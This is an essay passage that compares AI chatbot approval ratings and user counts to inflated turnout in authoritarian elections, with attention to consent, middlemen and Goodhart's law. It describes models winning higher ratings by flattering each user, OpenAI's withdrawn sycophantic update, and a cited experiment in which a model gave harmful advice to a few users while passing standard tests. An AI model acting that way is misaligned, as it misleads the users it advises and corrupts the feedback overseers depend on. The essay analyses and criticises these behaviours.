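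The best reply is that a misleading figure doesn't require force. Guriev and Treisman's informational autocrats use little of it, because citizens who don't know what has gone wrong won't protest. AI users are free to complain, but they too can be unaware of what there is to complain about. In Zou's survey, more than 80 percent were concerned about what happens to their conversations, but roughly 60 percent didn't know whether their assistant's maker used those conversations for training. Those who did know had taken more steps to protect themselves, and knowing made more difference than an extra point of concern on a five-point scale.

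Still, outside the workplace people have little reason to fake approval, and anyone who doubts a company's figures can commission a survey without fear of arrest.

### When nobody means to deceive

A regime that inflates turnout intends to mislead people, whereas a model can end up getting better ratings with worse answers even though everyone who worked on it wanted good ones. The contrast is slightly less sharp than it sounds, because in Rundlett and Svolik's theory nobody plans the total amount of fraud in an election, although each official who adds ballots knows they are doing it.

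An unintended distortion is easier to repair, because the company gains by finding it. OpenAI was able to withdraw its update and publish an explanation. A ruler usually already knows that the turnout figure is false, and correcting it would mean confessing. The company also deserves less blame, at least the first time it happens.

When training has favoured flattery without anyone noticing, the problem is harder to find than deliberate fraud, though, because no employee knows about it and can report it. Fraud creates witnesses. Russian deputy governors talked to Meduza about their targets, and people in Khabarovsk described the database their names had gone into. The company also doesn't know how large a correction to make. A manager who fakes 30 thumbs-up can subtract them, but the company has no record of which ones its model gained by agreeing with people.

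This seems to make the score harder to interpret but easier to fix. The company may not stay innocent, either. Once it has compared two versions and learned that the higher-rated one gives worse advice, it would be releasing that version knowingly.

### A candidate who talks to every voter alone

In authoritarian elections, officials, employers and broadcasters inflate a candidate's results. A chatbot can inflate its own score, because it writes the answers that users rate. It can also tailor those answers to win each user's approval. This would be like a candidate speaking privately to each voter just before they marked the ballot, with notes on all their earlier conversations.

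Suppose users ask a chatbot whether to quit their jobs. Half hope to hear yes and half hope to hear no. A frank answer gets a thumbs-up from 60 percent of each group. A model that always says yes pleases 80 percent of the first group but only 30 percent of the second, so its approval is

(80 + 30) / 2 = 55 percent

which is lower than for frankness. A model that tells each user what they hope to hear gets 80 percent. Propaganda on national television has to please people who want different things, and that limits how far it can go. Flattery fitted to each user has no such limit.

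Political canvassers also adjust their pitch at every door, and the landlord who delivers a village's votes knows each family's debts. But neighbours can compare what they heard, and a journalist can record a candidate promising opposite things in two towns, whereas people rarely compare their private chatbot conversations.

Unlike election observers, testers can ask a model the same question a thousand times, change only what the user seems to want, and count how often the advice changes. In the example above, the share of answers recommending that the user quit would jump from 0 to 100 percent. But testers have to know what to change. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, standard tests missed a model that gave harmful advice to only 2 percent of its users.

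### What a big number entitles anyone to

An election result gives the winner the right to rule, whereas a rating helps a company decide which version of a product to release. If the rating is wrong, the result is usually a worse product. On this view, it is a mistake to call users' clicks "consent", because they are feedback on a product and don't grant anyone authority.

That is fair as long as nobody presents use as public agreement. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, came close to doing so at the TED conference in April 2025. The interviewer, Chris Anderson, asked whether he would attend a small summit of ethicists to agree on safety limits. Altman said he was "much more interested in what our hundreds of millions of users want" and that small elite summits had decided too much in the past, according to The Singju Post's transcript, *OpenAI's Sam Altman on the future of AI safety and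 power*.

Altman said AI could talk to everybody on earth and learn what they value, which would be more like a huge consultation than a count of visits. When Anderson warned about the unintended consequences of what hundreds of millions of people do, Altman had a decent answer, which was that a hundred people in a room have caused some too. But OpenAI's billion monthly users are only about an eighth of humanity. The company would also build the system that asks the questions, discusses people's answers with them and reports the result, a combination of jobs similar to that of Russian officials who both campaign and count votes.

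Users' wishes can decide matters that affect other people, as in an example Altman gave. OpenAI loosened the limits on its image generator because, he said, the "elites in the room" had misjudged what people wanted and the company couldn't point to real harm. But someone who appears in an insulting picture may never have used the product.

In the same interview, Altman told Anderson that AI would bring great benefits and added, "you use it every day, you like it". Anderson did use it every day, but he also spent much of the interview asking whether it was dangerous. Just before that remark, Altman had described a person who loves talking to ChatGPT but wishes that AI weren't happening, or were happening more slowly, and he called such fears rational. So he evidently doesn't think that using AI means agreeing with everything AI companies do, and he didn't go as far in the interview as Khamenei,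 who described turnout as support for the whole system.

Polls suggest that many people are like the one he described. *Media Monitor*, summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that one in four American adults uses a chatbot every day. But more adults expect AI to affect them negatively than positively, and 71 percent would oppose a new AI data centre in their area. Navigator Research's *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026) found that AI companies and their leaders were unpopular, though many people regularly used AI, even for questions about their health or household budget. In the magazine's view, people mainly resent how hard companies push AI into every part of life.

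A tougher argument is that what people do matters more than what they tell pollsters. 404 Media's *a16z says you actually love social media* describes an essay from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz in which Thelot makes this argument about social media. In Thelot's account, people say they hate the platforms and feel trapped there, but they keep coming back, and the platforms have more users than ever. The TikTok experiment is a good answer to the general claim, since students in it would have paid to have everyone's account switched off.

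Someone can sensibly use a chatbot to draft a letter and vote against the data centre that runs it. Egan and colleagues found that consumers care much less about which company they use than about having AI at all, so even switching from ChatGPT to Gemini shows a preference between products and is little evidence of what someone thinks about the wider question. People who live next to the data centre and have never opened a chatbot can't express even a product preference by switching.

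### Is this just Goodhart's law?

A sceptic could accept all of this and still question whether the comparison with elections is needed to understand it. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that statistical patterns tend to break down when governments rely on them for control. A more general version of his observation explains much of what happens to AI scores. OpenAI rewarded its model for thumbs-up ratings, and the model became more pleasing. A company demanded 200 queries, so staff sent 200. Meta wanted to rank high on a leaderboard, so it entered a model tuned for the leaderboard's voters.

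The sceptic can cite *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), in which Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish several ways a measure can fail. One is that choosing the highest score also selects for luck, which is the problem with publishing the best of 27 versions. Another is that people game the measure.

The sceptic is mostly right about sycophancy. Elections help explain how people can sincerely approve of something because they lack information, but an engineer trying to prevent another flattering model would learn more from research on rewards.

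Elections are more useful for studying middlemen. Goodhart's law gives a reason to expect a target to distort behaviour, but not to expect the total to overshoot what the person at the top wanted. Suppose a ruler asks for 50 percent turnout, and the governor, the mayor and the employer each raise the target by a twentieth to be safe. Staff then hear a target of

50 × 1.05³ ≈ 58 percent

although nobody in the chain was especially zealous. An auditor looking at AI use in a large company should therefore ask what each layer of management demanded, as well as what the chief executive ordered. The sceptic can reply that factories under Soviet planning had middlemen with quotas too. That is true, so this is really a lesson about hierarchies, and elections happen to be a well-documented case.

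Turnout and approval rates both depend on who is counted in the denominator. Hong Kong's turnout rate rose while fewer people voted, and a chatbot's approval rate can rise while it loses users. Statisticians already call the second problem survivorship bias, and Awan and colleagues used that concept without drawing on political science. The comparison with elections adds a reminder to ask who decides which people count, and whether that person gains from the decision.

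A stronger case for the comparison with elections is that it offers tests for fabrication, which Goodhart's law doesn't. People who suspected officials of lying, but had only the officials' own figures, looked for round numbers and compared turnout with vote share. Neither test would catch an AI system that wins approval through flattery, because the users' clicks are real.

The most distinctive lesson from elections is about consent. Goodhart's law concerns whether a measure still tracks what it is supposed to track. A count of active users may do that perfectly if no one has padded it or set a target for it. But even an accurate count of a billion users can't show that they agreed to anything beyond using the product, or that they could comfortably have refused. Exam results and hospital waiting times rarely raise this problem, because schools and hospitals don't use them to claim a right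 to govern. Rulers often use turnout that way, and political scientists have spent decades working out when to believe them.

### Calling things rigged

The comparison can also do harm. In occupied Donetsk, people voted with an armed soldier standing nearby. Describing a badly designed feedback button in the same terms insults them, even if the writer carefully explains that only the mechanism is similar. It also helps their rulers, because if all approval is manufactured, then a government that stuffs ballot boxes is doing nothing unusual.

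Comparing how two figures go wrong doesn't make the wrongs equal, but readers remember the word "rigged" better than that qualification. Electoral vocabulary seems justified only where someone has used power over people, or over the count, to get the figure. Even then, a plain description is usually better, since a sentence like "Staff had to send 200 queries a month or pay a fine" is damning enough.

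Ordinary measurement also needs protecting. A company that asks for ratings or counts return visits is usually trying to find out what works, as it should. Awan and colleagues asked 69 paying ChatGPT users what they would do if the price rose by a quarter. About 20 percent said they would switch to a competitor and 14 percent said they would give up AI tools. The rest would keep their plan or move to a cheaper one, so most would still be customers, some of them annoyed. If companies stopped asking for ratings because it had come to seem sinister, those customers would lose the easiest way to complain.
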